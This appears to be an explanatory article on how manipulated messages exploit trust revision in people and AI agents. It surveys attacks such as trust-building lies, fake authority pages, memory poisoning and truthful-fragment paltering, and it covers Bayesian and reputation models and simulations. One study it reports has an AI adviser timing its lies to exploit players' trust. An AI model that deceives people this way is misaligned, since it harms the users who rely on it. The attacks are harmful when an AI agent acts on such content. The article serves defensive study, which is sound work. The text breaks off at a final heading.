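# How manipulated messages exploit the way AI systems and people revise their trust in sources

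## What it means to revise trust in a source, and what an attacker can gain from it

Trust in a source is a receiver's estimate of how often that source's claims are true. The receiver may be a person or an AI system, and the source may be a person, a news outlet, a website, a document, a tool or another AI system. Receivers revise the estimate as they hear more from the source, and anyone who understands how they revise it can choose messages to shift it.

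Suppose an AI assistant looks up products for its user and keeps returning to one review site. The site's owner publishes nine true claims to earn the assistant's trust, then deliberately publishes a false one about a product in which the owner has a stake. The page with the false claim may contain nothing suspicious. The assistant has a fair reason to believe the claim, since nine true claims out of nine is a better record than most websites have, and it passes the falsehood on to the user.

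The assistant must estimate both whether the tenth claim is true and how reliable the site is, meaning how often its claims are true. Each estimate depends on the other. A listener who hears somebody announce that the Earth is flat thinks less of the speaker, and a listener who already thinks well of a speaker takes an odd claim more seriously. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found influence in both directions in experiments on people, as the Bayesian models they were testing predict. Revising these estimates is hard when a receiver is confident in both its own view and the source, and the two conflict. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) give an example in *Epistemic Vigilance*. Gil looks to be in his early twenties, but Lucy says he must be in his early thirties. Either the listener or Lucy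 has misjudged his age, and it is not obvious which.

It also matters how the assistant judged the first nine claims to be right. If its user bought the products and reported back, the assistant revised its trust using independent feedback, which is called outcome-based updating. If the claims merely agreed with what the assistant already believed, it used belief-based updating. This is easier to exploit because the owner only has to repeat what the assistant believes, including its mistakes, rather than tell the truth nine times. Belief-based updating also lowers the assistant's trust in an honest source that brings surprising news.

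A site that tells one lie after a run of true claims may lose little trust. Suppose a receiver estimates a site's reliability as the share of its claims that were true, and starts the count with one imaginary true claim and one imaginary false one, so that its first estimate is 0.5. After nine true claims, the estimate is 10/11, or 0.91. If the receiver finds out that the tenth claim was false, the estimate drops to 10/12, or 0.83, which is still far above the 0.5 it would give a site it had never seen. If it never finds out and counts the tenth claim as true, the estimate rises to 11/12, or 0.92.

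### The attacker's options

Security research on AI agents (AI systems that search, read and act for a user) has mostly focused on commands hidden in web pages. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argued that an attacker doesn't need them. For example, an airline ticket seller might falsely promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter that looks for commands will pass this promise because it contains none, but it lures the agent just as well as a command would. Most of the attacks below work through information alone.

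The owner of the review site mounts a trust-building attack, earning trust and then using it to pass off a falsehood. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, gave an early formal account of this strategy. When one party cannot see another's motives, the other can build credibility by consistently giving accurate information, and in some situations benefits from later exploiting it. Engineers who build reputation systems, which score the members of a network on past behaviour, call this an on-off attack. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) uses the notation *n*G-*m*B for an attacker that alternates *n* good acts with *m* bad ones, so the review site is a 9G-1B attacker. Reputation systems often treat an occasional bad act as a passing error, which lets the attacker repeat the cycle.

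Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) automated the timing of an AI adviser's lies in *Learning to Lie*. The adviser answered trivia questions alongside teams of three people. It kept to 75% accuracy for the first ten rounds. For the next fifteen, it chose when to lie using a model of how the players' trust would change. When it lied, it agreed with the player who had been most accurate so far, provided that player was wrong in that round.

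An attacker who doesn't want to spend time earning trust can fake authority, for example by publishing a page under the name of an institute that does not exist. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) includes such pages, with a plausible address and invented credentials, among its attacks on AI search tools. Making up a figure for a source's past accuracy may also help. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), language models followed the same false claim more often when the prompt gave its source a higher rate of past accuracy. An attacker can also cite a source that the model cannot check, as in *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), where simulated users disputed a model's correct answer by naming a textbook with invented authors.

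Attackers can also destroy trust that an honest source deserves. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had coding agents choose between two software packages. The description of the attacker's package included a false claim that the other was no longer being developed. In the paper's example, the agent installed the attacker's package, although the other had a release fourteen months newer and sixty-nine times the weekly downloads. The false claim worked in all 72 pairs of packages, both with and without labels identifying each description as its publisher's own words. Across thirteen other agents, it succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with some agents almost always misled and others never.

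Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. An attacker can insert a judgment about a source directly into those notes, bypassing the process by which the assistant would normally revise its trust. For example, Microsoft (2026) found links containing instructions for assistants to remember a company as a trusted source.

Finally, an attacker may mislead using only true statements, which psychologists call paltering. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, arranged truthful fragments of news into feeds that hinted at a rumour without stating it. In one feed, posts about the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack, and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, which none of the posts established.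 Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours. Checking each post would only confirm that it was true, so the source's record improves even though the receiver is misled.

### Initial trust, credulity, scepticism and vigilance

Initial trust is the trust a receiver gives a source before it has any record of it. In the counting example it was one half. Had the receiver begun with nine imaginary true claims and one false one, it would have been inclined to believe a lie from the review site on the first day. Most reputation systems give newcomers an arbitrary or neutral score, according to *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, which can overrate a malicious newcomer or penalise an honest one. The starting score also limits the harm a bad record can do, because a participant whose score has fallen below it can abandon the account and return under a new name.

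Credulity is a readiness to accept claims, and scepticism is a reluctance to accept them, in both cases regardless of whether the claims are true. Neither implies any skill at telling true claims from false ones.

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about how trusting people should be. John Locke thought that other people's opinions add nothing to our knowledge, even when they are true. Thomas Reid answered that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He called the second disposition the Principle of Credulity and thought people were entitled to rely on it. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to find experimental support for something like Reid's view. They showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by a signal indicating whether the statement was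 true or false, and sometimes distracted them during the signal. Distraction made participants more likely to remember false statements as true, as would be expected if people accept a statement first and reject it only afterwards.

Sperber and colleagues doubt that much follows from this, because what a Monishna is makes no difference to listeners. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", and automatic acceptance disappeared.

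They propose that people have a capacity for epistemic vigilance, which assesses both the source of a message and its content. Vigilance is compatible with a great deal of trust. People can walk through a crowded street without fear of collision because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else. A reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, in the sense of intending to share what she knows, so vigilance towards a source assesses both qualities. One may trust Joan on Japanese prints and trust her less when she is selling one. The review site's owner knew the facts about all ten products but had a different motive on the tenth, and a tally of past accuracy is a poor guide to motive.

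### Separating discrimination from bias

A receiver that rejects more falsehoods may have become more vigilant, or it may be rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Basta and colleagues used it to score language models under pressure from users, and the same measures serve for any receiver that accepts or rejects claims. Let *H* be the rate at which the receiver accepts true claims and *F* the rate at which it accepts false ones. Then

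d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.15) is about −1.04.

The model behind the formulas assumes that each claim produces some degree of conviction in the receiver, who accepts the claim if that conviction exceeds a threshold. Convictions about true claims form a bell curve, and convictions about false claims form another of the same width, centred lower if the receiver has any ability to tell them apart. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two centres. When it is zero, the receiver accepts true and false claims equally often. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means the receiver is generally ready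 to accept claims (credulity), and a positive c means the receiver is generally reluctant to accept them (scepticism).

Suppose a receiver accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Its d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or 1.03, and its c is −½(1.28 + 0.25), or −0.77. After someone warns it to be careful, it becomes stricter and accepts 50% of true claims and 15% of false ones. Its d′ is now 0 + 1.04, or 1.04, and its c is −½(0 − 1.04), or +0.52. For comparison, the third row below shows a receiver that rejects as many false claims as the stricter one but accepts as many true claims as the receiver did before the warning.

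| Receiver | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Stricter | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.04 | +0.52 |
| More discerning | 0.90 | 0.15 | 2.32 | −0.12 |

The warning cut the number of false claims the receiver accepted by three quarters, but did not make it better at telling true claims from false ones. Whether the warning helps depends on what share of the claims it reads are true. With 100 true and 100 false claims, the number the receiver judges correctly rises from 130 to 135. With 900 true and 100 false, that number falls from 850 to 535.

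Language models can show the same pattern. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reviewed the statistics behind single claims, and all six criticised every claim, including the valid ones. A score that counted only the faults they caught would have been perfect. When Basta and colleagues instructed models to change an answer only on evidence that held up on a second look, the instruction mainly shifted the criterion, c. An attacker may even benefit from this sort of caution, because a receiver that rejects honest sources has done some of the work of discrediting them. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* measures how often a defensive agent rejects legitimate sources along with the attacker's claim.

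The measures become unreliable when the rates they are calculated from are near 0% or 100%. Basta and colleagues therefore set aside their estimates for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave way in 96 to 100% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong. The measures also assume equally wide curves, and this assumption often goes untested. A d′ measured on an ordinary mixture of claims may overstate protection against an attacker who chooses which falsehood to tell and when. The measures also miss paltering, in which every statement is true, unless the experimenter scores the conclusion the receiver draws.

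### What kinds of evidence there are

A formal model can show what follows from its assumptions, such as when a sender gains more by exploiting a good reputation than by keeping it, but not whether real receivers meet those assumptions. Simulations are useful when many receivers influence one another, because the results are too complicated to work out by hand. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), two colluding agents praised each other and slandered honest ones, and most of the language models playing the honest agents held their own against them. This result depends on the game's rules and payoffs.

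Experiments on people can establish causes because the experimenter decides what the source claims and whether it is true, but they usually involve a short session with little at stake. Tests of language models allow the same control on a much larger scale (about 23,000 conversations in the first study by Basta and colleagues), but their results are specific to particular models and prompts, some of which will soon be out of date. Observation of deployed systems can show that real attackers use a method. It is much worse at showing how often the method succeeds, because the people it misleads seldom know.

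## Formal models of belief and trust revised together

Under Bayes' rule, a receiver multiplies its initial probability for each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. When the evidence is someone's word, the receiver must use the same message to revise both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have modeled how to do this. Their models differ mainly in what they assume a bad source is like, and this assumption determines how easily an attacker can pass for a good one.

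### Truth-tellers and coin-flippers

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out the simplest of these models in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In it, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable source asserts the claim with a fixed probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true. The receiver starts with a probability *h* that the claim is true (its belief) and a probability *r* that the source is reliable (its trust). It treats the two as independent, since the facts don't usually depend on who is describing them.

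Once the source has asserted the claim, the four possible combinations have these weights:

| | Reliable source | Unreliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | hr | h(1 − r)a |
| Claim false | 0 | (1 − h)(1 − r)a |

The zero is there because a reliable source never asserts a falsehood. The top row divided by the total is the new belief, and the left column divided by the total is the new trust:

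belief = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

trust = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Each report multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by *h*/*a*, where *h* is the probability the receiver gave the claim before the report and *a* is the probability that a source answering at random would assert it. Trust therefore rises when *h* is greater than *a*. If *a* is one half, trust rises after any claim the receiver already thought more likely true than false, and falls after any claim it thought more likely false.

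The coin toss represents the receiver's ignorance of how a bad source arrives at its reports. Since a coin-flipper is right half the time, a trust of 0.6 in this model means the receiver expects 80% of the source's reports to be true. An early paper in the same line of work, *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, described partly reliable sources as better than a randomizer but worse than a truth-teller. A receiver that cannot tell whether a source is a randomizer or a truth-teller will treat it as something in between.

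### The trust-building attack, worked through

Suppose the owner of the review site wants an AI assistant to believe that a rival's heater is a fire risk. The assistant gives this claim a probability of 0.2 and trusts the site at 0.6. It sets *a* at 0.5 and receives no outside feedback. If the owner simply publishes the claim, the assistant's belief rises to 0.16/0.32, or 0.50, and its trust in the site falls to 0.12/0.32, or 0.375.

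Now suppose the owner first publishes three claims on separate matters, each of which the assistant already believes with probability 0.8. Each claim multiplies the odds of reliability by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so trust rises from 0.6 to 0.86. The assistant's belief in the same claim about the heater now reaches 0.77. The table also gives the figures for an assistant that started out suspicious.

| Initial trust | Agreeable claims first | Trust before the falsehood | Belief in the falsehood | Trust afterwards |
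|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

After three agreeable claims and a lie, the assistant trusts the site more than it did at the start. The lie multiplied the odds that the site is reliable by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, while each agreeable claim multiplied them by 1.6. Two agreeable claims are enough to offset a lie, because 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 is slightly more than 1. The site's owner can therefore keep telling surprising lies indefinitely without a net loss of trust, as long as two agreeable claims accompany each lie.

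The calculation doesn't depend on whether the heater really is a fire risk, so an honest site that reported a real fault would lose exactly as much trust as the lying one. If the honest site reported three surprising truths in a row, each of which the assistant had given a probability of 0.2, the assistant's trust in the site would fall from 0.6 to 0.375, then 0.19, then 0.09. The third report would raise the assistant's belief in that claim only from 0.2 to 0.27.

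Low initial trust protects the assistant from a stranger's lie on the first day, but a patient attacker can easily overcome it. The odds that a source is reliable are six times lower at a trust of 0.2 than at 0.6, and the attacker can make up the difference with about four more agreeable messages. A whistleblower with one thing to say can't build trust this way, so the assistant ends up giving that claim a probability of 0.27.

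An attacker with several websites can gain trust faster. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch point out that the Bovens–Hartmann model predicts a U-shaped course for trust after a report of something unlikely. In the example, the first site's report about the heater lowers trust in that site from 0.6 to 0.375. If a second site, equally trusted and apparently independent, then says the same, belief in the fire risk rises to 0.80 and trust in the first site returns to 0.6. A third site raises belief to 0.94 and trust in the first site to 0.71. These updates are correct if the three sites are independent, but if one owner runs them all, the assistant has counted the same source three times.

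### Sources that are reliably wrong

In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a source is at worst uninformative. The philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere also allowed for sources that are wrong more often than chance, whose claims are evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues call this anti-reliability. In their example, a used-car dealer recommends one car over another, and a wary customer takes this as a reason to prefer the second.

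Trust in the Olsson–Angere model is a curve spread over every possible reliability from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Its mean, *t*, does the work when the receiver revises its belief. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, give the two rules:

new belief = th / [th + (1 − t)(1 − h)]

new weight on reliability x = old weight × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [th + (1 − t)(1 − h)]

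The bracket in the numerator of the second rule is the probability that a source of reliability *x* would have asserted the claim. The receiver therefore shifts weight towards high reliabilities if it thinks the claim probable, and towards low ones if it thinks the claim improbable.

With a mean trust of 0.8, belief in a claim rises from 0.2 to 0.50, as in the Bovens–Hartmann example, where the receiver also expected four reports in five to be true. At a mean of 0.5, belief stays at 0.2, because the receiver expects the source to be right only half the time. At a mean of one third, it falls to 0.11. This drop gives an attacker a new way to make a receiver disbelieve a true claim, which is to arrange for a thoroughly distrusted source to endorse it.

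A receiver that allows for anti-reliability still generally fails to recognise a systematic liar if it begins with even mild trust. Suppose a receiver has no opinion about a claim (*h* = 0.5) and a mean trust of 0.67, with a probability density over trust that rises linearly from zero. A liar asserts the same falsehood three times. The first assertion raises belief to 0.67. The second raises belief to 0.80, and it also raises trust to 0.70 because the receiver checks it against a belief that the first assertion strengthened. After the third, belief is 0.90 and trust is 0.75.

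Part of the trouble is that this receiver processes the reports one at a time and forgets that its current belief came from the same source. This also makes the result depend on the order in which reports arrive, which is hard to defend. A receiver that used all the reports in a single calculation would avoid the order effects but would still be vulnerable to repetition. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, an unreliable source answers as if by flipping a coin, so it has only a one-in-eight chance of asserting a given claim three times in a row. Three bare repetitions of the story about the heater therefore raise belief from 0.2 to 0.76 and trust from 0.6 to 0.71. The model includes no other kind of unreliable source, so a liar who sticks to the same story looks like a truth-teller.

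Von Sydow and colleagues describe simulations suggesting that belief-based updating of trust may achieve little for isolated receivers. Each receiver heard ten reports on one claim from one source, starting with a trust of about two thirds. Receivers that revised their trust were about as accurate as a receiver that never did. They did slightly worse when the source was mostly truthful, and they failed to detect systematic liars. They did better than the fixed-trust receiver only when they began with accurate knowledge of how often the hypothesis was true, as one would expect when receivers judge a source by their own beliefs. When many such receivers talk to each other, they can also split into opposed camps.

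### Counting how claims turned out

Outcome-based updating avoids much of this by waiting to see whether claims were true. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) built a reputation system on the most common version, which uses the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. The receiver begins with a flat curve, on which every reliability is equally plausible. After *s* claims have proved true and *f* have proved false, the curve has a mean of

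(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and it grows narrower as the record grows longer. This is the formula behind the earlier count for the review site, with its one imaginary true claim and one imaginary false one.

Counting outcomes lowers trust in a source that tells agreeable falsehoods and raises trust in one that tells surprising truths. But a single falsehood lowers trust only slightly, because the method assumes that even a reliable source is sometimes wrong. If a source is right 90% of the time, one failure in ten is no surprise. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a reliable source never errs, so a single proven falsehood sends trust to zero for good. A record of nine verified truths and one verified lie therefore leaves trust at 0.83 under outcome counting and at 0 under the Bovens–Hartmann model. The gap comes from the models' different assumptions about reliability, since the evidence about the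 source is the same. A receiver that adopts the stricter model will stop trusting an attacker after one proven lie, but it will also dismiss every honest source that has ever been proven wrong.

The Beta model makes another assumption that an attacker can exploit. As ElSalamouny (2009) explains, it represents a source's behaviour by one fixed probability. This does not fit someone carrying out a trust-building attack, who plans to change their behaviour. The count also ignores how much each claim matters, so an honest site that gets one minor detail in ten wrong receives the same score as a site whose owner tells a profitable lie in every tenth claim.

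Designers can make failures count for more, for example by counting each lie as five. They can also make old evidence count for less, for example by having the receiver shrink both counts by 20%, excluding the two imaginary claims, before adding each new outcome.

| Rule | After nine truths | After one lie | Long-run average for an honest source that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
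| Each lie counts as five | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Old evidence fades by 20% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The heavier penalty sharply lowers the attacker's score after its first lie, but it also applies to an honest source's mistakes, and leaves that source with a score far below its real accuracy. The penalty also has less effect after a longer build-up. After fifty true statements, a lie that counts as five lowers the score only to 0.89.

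Forgetting limits how much trust a source can build up, since even an endless run of truths raises the score no higher than 0.86. It therefore works well against a source that starts lying and keeps lying. After a hundred truths followed by three lies, the score is 0.96 under the plain count but 0.51 under the fading count. Forgetting works less well against an attacker who lies only occasionally, because the receiver forgets lies as fast as it forgets truths. After ten more truths, an old lie counts for about a tenth of what it did at first.

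Initial trust matters more here than in the Bovens–Hartmann model. From the flat start, a source needs eight verified truths to reach 0.9. If the receiver instead begins with one imaginary truth and four imaginary falsehoods, so that its first estimate is 0.2, the source needs thirty-five. Evidence adds to a count here, whereas in the Bovens–Hartmann model it multiplies the odds, which overcomes low initial trust more quickly. The protection offered by initial scepticism therefore depends heavily on how the receiver learns, and honest newcomers must supply as many verified truths as attackers to gain the same trust.

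Outcome-based updating assumes that the receiver can find out what was true. Von Sydow and colleagues use the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability becomes clear once enough of the women who took it have or have not had babies. They also raise the philosophical worry that this method requires complete trust in the outcomes, which itself needs justification. The worry is also practical. If the assistant learns about products from buyers' comments, those comments are claims from further sources, and the site's owner may be writing some of them.

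### How much to lie when some lies go unrecorded

Many lies are never discovered, and a calculating sender will allow for that. Sobel described when a sender benefits more from building a reputation than from exploiting it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, worked out the best rate of lying for a sender whose record is incomplete.

Their sender sells refurbished phones to a stream of buyers, each of whom buys at most once. It always describes good phones as good. When a phone is bad, it can say so, in which case nobody buys, or it can misdescribe the phone. A platform keeps a public honesty score in which recent events weigh most. Honest admissions always enter the score, but a misdescription enters only if somebody detects it, which happens with probability γ. If the seller lies about a share *u* of its bad phones, the score settles at

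(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

If a seller lies about half its bad phones and the platform detects 30% of those lies, the seller's honesty score is 0.77 instead of 0.50. The platform doesn't record undetected lies, so the score is the share of honest acts among the acts it recorded.

Buyers in the main version of the model take the score at face value. Suppose 30% of phones are good and a buyer loses as much on a bad phone as she gains on a good one. A seller who is always honest would then make 0.30 sales per period, and the formulas give the following best policies for the seller.

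| Lies detected | Bad phones misdescribed | Honesty score | True honesty rate | Sales per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 41% | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

When the platform detects a larger share of the seller's lies, the seller lies less but ends up with a lower honesty score. Keeping a high score now means giving up more sales, so the seller settles for a lower one. A platform that judged its inspectors by the average honesty score would wrongly conclude that they were making sellers less honest.

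Arcaklioglu and Eksin also asked whether the seller should alternate between building up its score and exploiting it. They proved that when the score moves slowly, no pattern of behaviour earns more in the long run than holding the score at the single best level. A cycle returns the score to where it began, so whatever the seller gains by exploiting its score, it loses while rebuilding it.

This result suggests that the on-off attack doesn't pay when every lie is worth about the same and the seller can switch between honesty and lying at no cost. The proof relies on both conditions. In the paper's simulations, cycles were profitable when demand was seasonal, and letting the score swing over a wide range was profitable when switching was costly. The paper also mentions earlier work in which cycles arose with fully rational buyers who saw only a limited record. The review site's owner has nine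 products he doesn't care about and one he does, so his situation is much closer to seasonal demand than to a steady trade in phones.

Undeserved initial trust also gives a sender a fixed gain, available only once under any one name, that a long-run average does not show. In the simulations, a seller using the best cutoff rule (honest below a certain score, lying above it) made about 7 more sales than its long-run rate would predict if it started with a score of 0.95, and about 11 fewer if it started at 0.05.

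If buyers know the detection rate, however, they can account for the lies missing from the record and work out the true rate of lying from the score, even without understanding the seller's motives. The seller then gains nothing from managing its score. Its best policy becomes either complete honesty or constant lying, depending on how much buyers mind a bad phone, and in the example its sales fall from 0.42 to 0.30.

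### Receivers that ask why the source is speaking

The review site's success in the worked attack depended on the assistant ignoring the site's motives. The assistant assumed that an unreliable source would make an agreeable claim half the time, but a manipulator would do so much more often. If the assistant had put that probability at 0.8, the same as for a reliable source, each agreeable claim would have multiplied the odds of reliability by 0.8/0.8, and the three claims would have left its trust unchanged. At 0.9, they would have lowered it. The drawback of this defence is that honest sources also make mostly agreeable claims, so a receiver that treats every agreeable claim as a sign of manipulation will never come to trust anyone.

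How much a verified truth should raise trust in a source depends on how often the receiver expects an enemy to tell the truth. In the kind of situation Sobel analysed, the receiver doesn't know whether the source is a friend or an enemy. A truthful claim multiplies the odds of "friend" by one over the probability that an enemy would have told the truth on that occasion. If the receiver expects an enemy to tell the truth half the time, nine verified truths multiply the odds by 512. If it expects an enemy to tell the truth nine times in ten while the stakes are low, nine low-stakes truths multiply the odds by only 2.6. If an enemy always tells the truth at low stakes, its low-stakes claims don't help the receiver distinguish it from a friend.

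Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, generalize this kind of suspicion. A source announces how its messages depend on the facts. The receiver gives this account a weight τ, which is its trust, and gives the remaining weight to an alternative account of how the messages are produced. It then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. Trust rises if the message was more probable under the announced account than under the alternative, and falls if it was less probable. The Bovens–Hartmann formulas are a special case in which the source claims always to tell the truth and the alternative is that a coin toss decides its message, regardless of the facts.

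A receiver with complete trust in a source considers only how much more probable a message is in one state of the world than in another. Under partial trust, the rarity of the message also matters. In Noor and Yang's example, a text message from a sibling's number asks for money. If the sibling often texts, the request is probably real. If the sibling nearly always calls, the same message seems more likely to come from a scammer, even though it would be no weaker as evidence of need if the sibling did write it. Noor and Yang proved that a receiver which no longer considers only relative probability, but otherwise meets the standard requirements of rational updating, must behave as though it were mixing two accounts of the message, as in this example.

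The alternative account can include a motive, such as payment. Suppose the review site claims to praise 90% of excellent products and 10% of the rest. A reader gives this claim a 0.6 chance of being true and otherwise suspects that the site is paid to praise everything. If the reader thought a product had a 0.2 chance of being excellent, praise raises that to 0.34, compared with 0.69 for somebody who took the site at its word. The reader's trust in the claim falls from 0.6 to 0.28, because a paid promoter was certain to praise the product, while an honest reviewer might not have.

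Criticism has the opposite effect. One harsh review raises the reader's trust to 1, because a site that praises everything would never have published it. This inference works against the promoter Noor and Yang describe, who targets only readers with complete trust and so never criticises anything. But an owner who expects suspicious readers can criticise a few products he has no stake in and then praise his own. The reader would be misled because he considers the sender's motive but not the possibility that the sender anticipates his reasoning. Noor and Yang's receiver also keeps the same trust and the same alternative whatever account the source announces, so implausibly grand claims of accuracy do not make it more suspicious.

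Knowing the direction of a bias can be enough to remove it. *How fake news can turn against its spreader* (Brody and Yuasa, 2025) models each message as a signal, random noise and possibly a planted bias. A receiver that knows the size of the bias subtracts it. If a receiver doesn't know about the bias and relies on that source alone, its beliefs shift in the direction the sender wanted.

Combining sources can reverse the effect of a planted bias, even if the receiver suspects nothing. If the same rumours and confusions affect two sources, and one carries a much stronger signal, the weaker source is mainly useful as a measure of the shared noise. The receiver subtracts part of the weaker source's signal from the stronger one's, and this also subtracts any bias planted in the weaker source. In Brody and Yuasa's example, the false source had a signal strength of 0.25 and the noise in the two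 sources had a correlation of 0.5. The bias worked as intended when the genuine source was equally weak, had no effect when the genuine source's strength was 0.5, and backfired at 0.75. This reversal requires the receiver to know both strengths and the correlation. A propagandist who also knew them could plant the opposite bias to get the intended effect.

Deori and Kulkarni (2024), in *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion*, studied a sender who commits to a rule for choosing messages and a receiver who knows the rule and tries to guess the truth. In their example, the sender is an influencer who earns money from the products she reviews. They showed that she can bring about any pattern of beliefs that satisfies what they call trust constraints. Her followers must be at least as likely to conclude that a product is average when it is average as when it is poor, and likewise for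 every other pair of qualities. She can therefore get them to take every poor product for average, but only if they also recognise every average product as average.

Deori and Kulkarni describe this as a requirement that every signal contain more truth than untruth. The requirement is weaker than it sounds because it compares the possibilities only two at a time. If good, average and poor products are equally common, the influencer could call them all average. She would be right a third of the time, and her followers, even knowing her strategy, would have no better guess.

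## Simulations of agents that judge each other's honesty

The formulas so far mostly describe one source and one receiver. In a group, a receiver also hears about a source from others, who may be mistaken or lying, and it may mistake its own opinion, repeated by others, for new information. Memories are limited, and several liars may compete for trust at once. To study such groups, researchers run simulations in which each agent is a short program with fixed rules, much simpler than a person or a language model.

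### The reputation game

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) describes a game in which agents talk only about each other's honesty. An agent's honesty is how often it says what it believes. The program fixes this frequency at the start, and all the agents, including the agent itself, have to estimate it. In each round, every agent starts one conversation, choosing a partner and an agent to discuss, which may be one of the two speakers. Each speaker makes a claim to the other about that agent's honesty. Both then revise their estimates of the agent they discussed, of each other and of themselves. Every agent wants a high reputation, which is the trust that the others place in it.

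An agent stores its opinion of another agent as a count of honest statements and a count of lies, and calculates trust from these with the Beta formula given earlier. But it seldom finds out which statements were lies, because most speakers reveal only 10% of their lies by "blushing". When a speaker doesn't blush, the listener can only estimate the probability that the message was honest, which is the message's credibility.

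After a doubtful message, the listener should keep track of two possibilities, that the speaker was honest and that it lied. But it can store only one pair of counts, for honest statements and lies, so it picks the pair that loses the least information. The loss can still be large. Suppose a listener has counted 1 honest statement and 23 lies from a speaker, who now claims a record of 23 honest statements and 1 lie. If the listener gives this claim an even chance of being honest, its new counts are 0 and 1.5. Its trust rises from 0.08 to 0.29, and a single doubtful claim has erased nearly all the evidence from 24 earlier statements.

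The agents also forget where their beliefs came from. *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* (2022), by the same researchers, explains that an agent cannot discard what it has already accepted from a source, even after concluding that the source was deceptive.

### How a listener weighs a message

The credibility of a message depends on the listener's trust in the speaker, *t*, and on a ratio *R*, which says how much more probable the message would be as a lie than as an honest statement:

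credibility = 1 / [1 + R(1/t − 1)]

The types of receiver differ in the cues they use to set *R*.

| Receiver | Cues |
|---|---|
| Naive | None; it believes everything |
| Uncritical | Trust in the speaker, blushing, confessions |
| Critical | The same, plus how surprising the message is |
| Smart | The same, plus whether the message looks more like the speaker's own opinion or like what the speaker wants the listener to think |

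A confession is a statement in which a speaker rates itself lower than the listener rates it. Listeners treat confessions as certainly honest, on the assumption that nobody would lie to look worse.

Surprise, *S*, is the size of the message's departure from the listener's current belief, divided by a reference scale. That scale is the median surprise of the last ten messages that surprised the listener at all. A critical listener multiplies *R* by *S*²/2, so a message looks more like a lie if *S* is above about 1.4 and more honest if *S* is below that.

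A liar takes advantage of this by guessing what the listener already believes about an agent and sending that belief back slightly altered. It shifts the belief upwards for itself and its friends (agents who have recently spoken of it more favourably than others have) and downwards for its enemies. If the guess is right and the liar and the listener have the same reference scale, the average surprise of the lies is 0.3. In an early version of the game, liars sent distorted versions of their own beliefs instead, and *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* reports that this "failed grandiosely".

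The formula gives the following credibilities for a message without a blush or a confession.

| Trust in the speaker | Uncritical listener | Critical, S = 0.3 | Critical, S = 3 | Critical, same surprising message after the scale doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The surprise cue, which uses belief-based updating to detect lies, protects well against big lies but is worse than no cue against small ones. For a speaker trusted at 0.1, an uncritical listener assigns a credibility of 0.11 whatever the speaker says, but a critical listener assigns 0.73 if the message is familiar enough. A well-trusted speaker's credibility also falls from 0.91 to 0.69 when the news is true but surprising.

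### What extra criticism achieved

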